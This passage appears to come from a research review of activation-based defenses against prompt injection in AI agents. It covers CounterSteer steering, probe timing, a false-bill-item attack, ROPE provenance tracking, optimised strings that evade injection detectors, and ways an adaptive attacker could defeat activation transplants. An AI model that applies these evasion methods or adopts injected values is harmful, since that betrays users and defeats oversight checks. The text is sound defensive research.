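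These attacks seem to resist CounterSteer partly because of their tone. Some of the most successful wordings were bland corrections to a value, with no claim of authority. CounterSteer's direction comes largely from attacks that do claim authority. It reduced the success of those attacks by 65–79%, but reduced the success of the bare instruction by only 34%.

The other is timing. Russinovich trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether it would adopt the attacker's value. On the injected text, their AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and at later points in the prompt it was no higher. When the model wrote out the argument, it was 0.82–0.90. In the transcripts, the model typically quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopts the value, writing it about 1,300 characters into its response. CounterSteer's edit has ended long before that. (The probes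 are linear, so the earlier activations might still hold the decision in a form that they can't read.)

Continuing to steer while the model writes didn't fix the problem. On 65 held-out cases, steering every generated token at the largest safe strength left four successful attacks instead of five. Adding it to the normal defense lowered the number of broken cases in the wording search from 13 to 11. The direction apparently doesn't control the model's decision at this point, even though the decision can be read from it.

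Gradient attacks on arguments broke only one of 52 cases, but Russinovich rightly doesn't count this as robustness. The first attack optimised for an immediate tool call, whereas in all 306 real successes the model reasoned before calling the tool. A second version allowed for the reasoning, but its optimisation mostly failed to converge.

Some attacks contain no instructions. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a user may ask the agent to pay whatever a document lists, and the successful attack adds a false item to the bill. AutoDojo succeeded on 45.8% of these tasks against CounterSteer, compared with 85.0% without a defense.

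A transplant would probably fail here for the same reason. Software that removes instructions from the document would leave the false item in place, so the model would pay it in the trusted run too, and copying internal states from that run would change nothing. If the trusted run left out the document entirely, the model would not see the false item, but it would not see any of the genuine ones either.

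Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with software that tracks where each value came from. One such system, ROPE, lets a value into a protected argument only if it came from the user or from a source that the user named. That would block an account number taken from a stranger's email, but not a false item in a bill that the user asked the agent to pay. Russinovich did not test the two defenses together.

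### Evading a detector that reads the same states

A detector can fail differently, because the attacker only has to make the probe classify the suspect run as ordinary. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two handwritten attacks on their own detector, which reads the change in activations after the data arrives. One presented the injected task as a step towards the user's task, and the other told the model to lie about its new instructions. The models still mentioned the injected task when asked what they were about to do, so neither disguise worked.

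Attacks using optimised text did much better. Jahed and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, showed that a single added string made all five of the detector's probes classify poisoned inputs as clean at once, for 93.9% of inputs on Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and 99.6% on Llama-3 8B.

Those percentages measure only evasion. An attacker also needs the model to carry out the injected task, which Jahed and Alouani checked only informally. Llama-3 behaved much as it did without the string, following some injections and ignoring others. Phi-3 mostly ignored the user's task and wrote about words in the string. In one example, the injected task asks for a function that squares a number, and the model rambles about databases before writing a database version of the function. Responses like this disrupt the user's work but don't give the attacker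 reliable control of the model.

Retraining the probes on such strings largely restored detection. On ten new strings, each of the five retrained Phi-3 probes recognised 80–99% of the attacks, while the original probes had caught almost none. Jahed and Alouani also found it very difficult to optimise new strings against the retrained probes. But retraining raised the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged from about 6% to about 15% when the probes decided by majority vote.

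This result matters for the gated repairs described earlier, although it may not apply to AGRI or ARGUS, which use different probes. Russinovich notes that neither AGRI, ARGUS, nor the similar defenses ICON, CachePrune and V-Steer was published with a test against an attacker who knows the defense and targets an agent.

### No adaptive test of a run-time transplant

A literature search found no test of a run-time transplant against an adaptive attacker. Neither Tai nor Irpan and colleagues tested their patches against one. In Jiang and colleagues' test, optimised noise often defeated ShiftDC, but that noise targeted the undefended model.

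ShiftDC corrects only the component of the activation along its safety direction, so an attacker could use a harmful image that affects the model through the rest of the activation. The attacker could also try to make the model write a harmless caption for a harmful image. The correction would then move the suspect run towards a reference in which nothing looks wrong.

An attacker with the model's weights can also use gradients to optimise through a transplant, because it is a fixed calculation between two layers, like CounterSteer's edit. If the trusted run reads only the user's instruction, its states don't depend on the attacker's text, so the attacker can act only through parts of the computation that the transplant doesn't cover. If the trusted run uses a caption or a cleaned document as its reference, the attacker can optimise against both runs at once.
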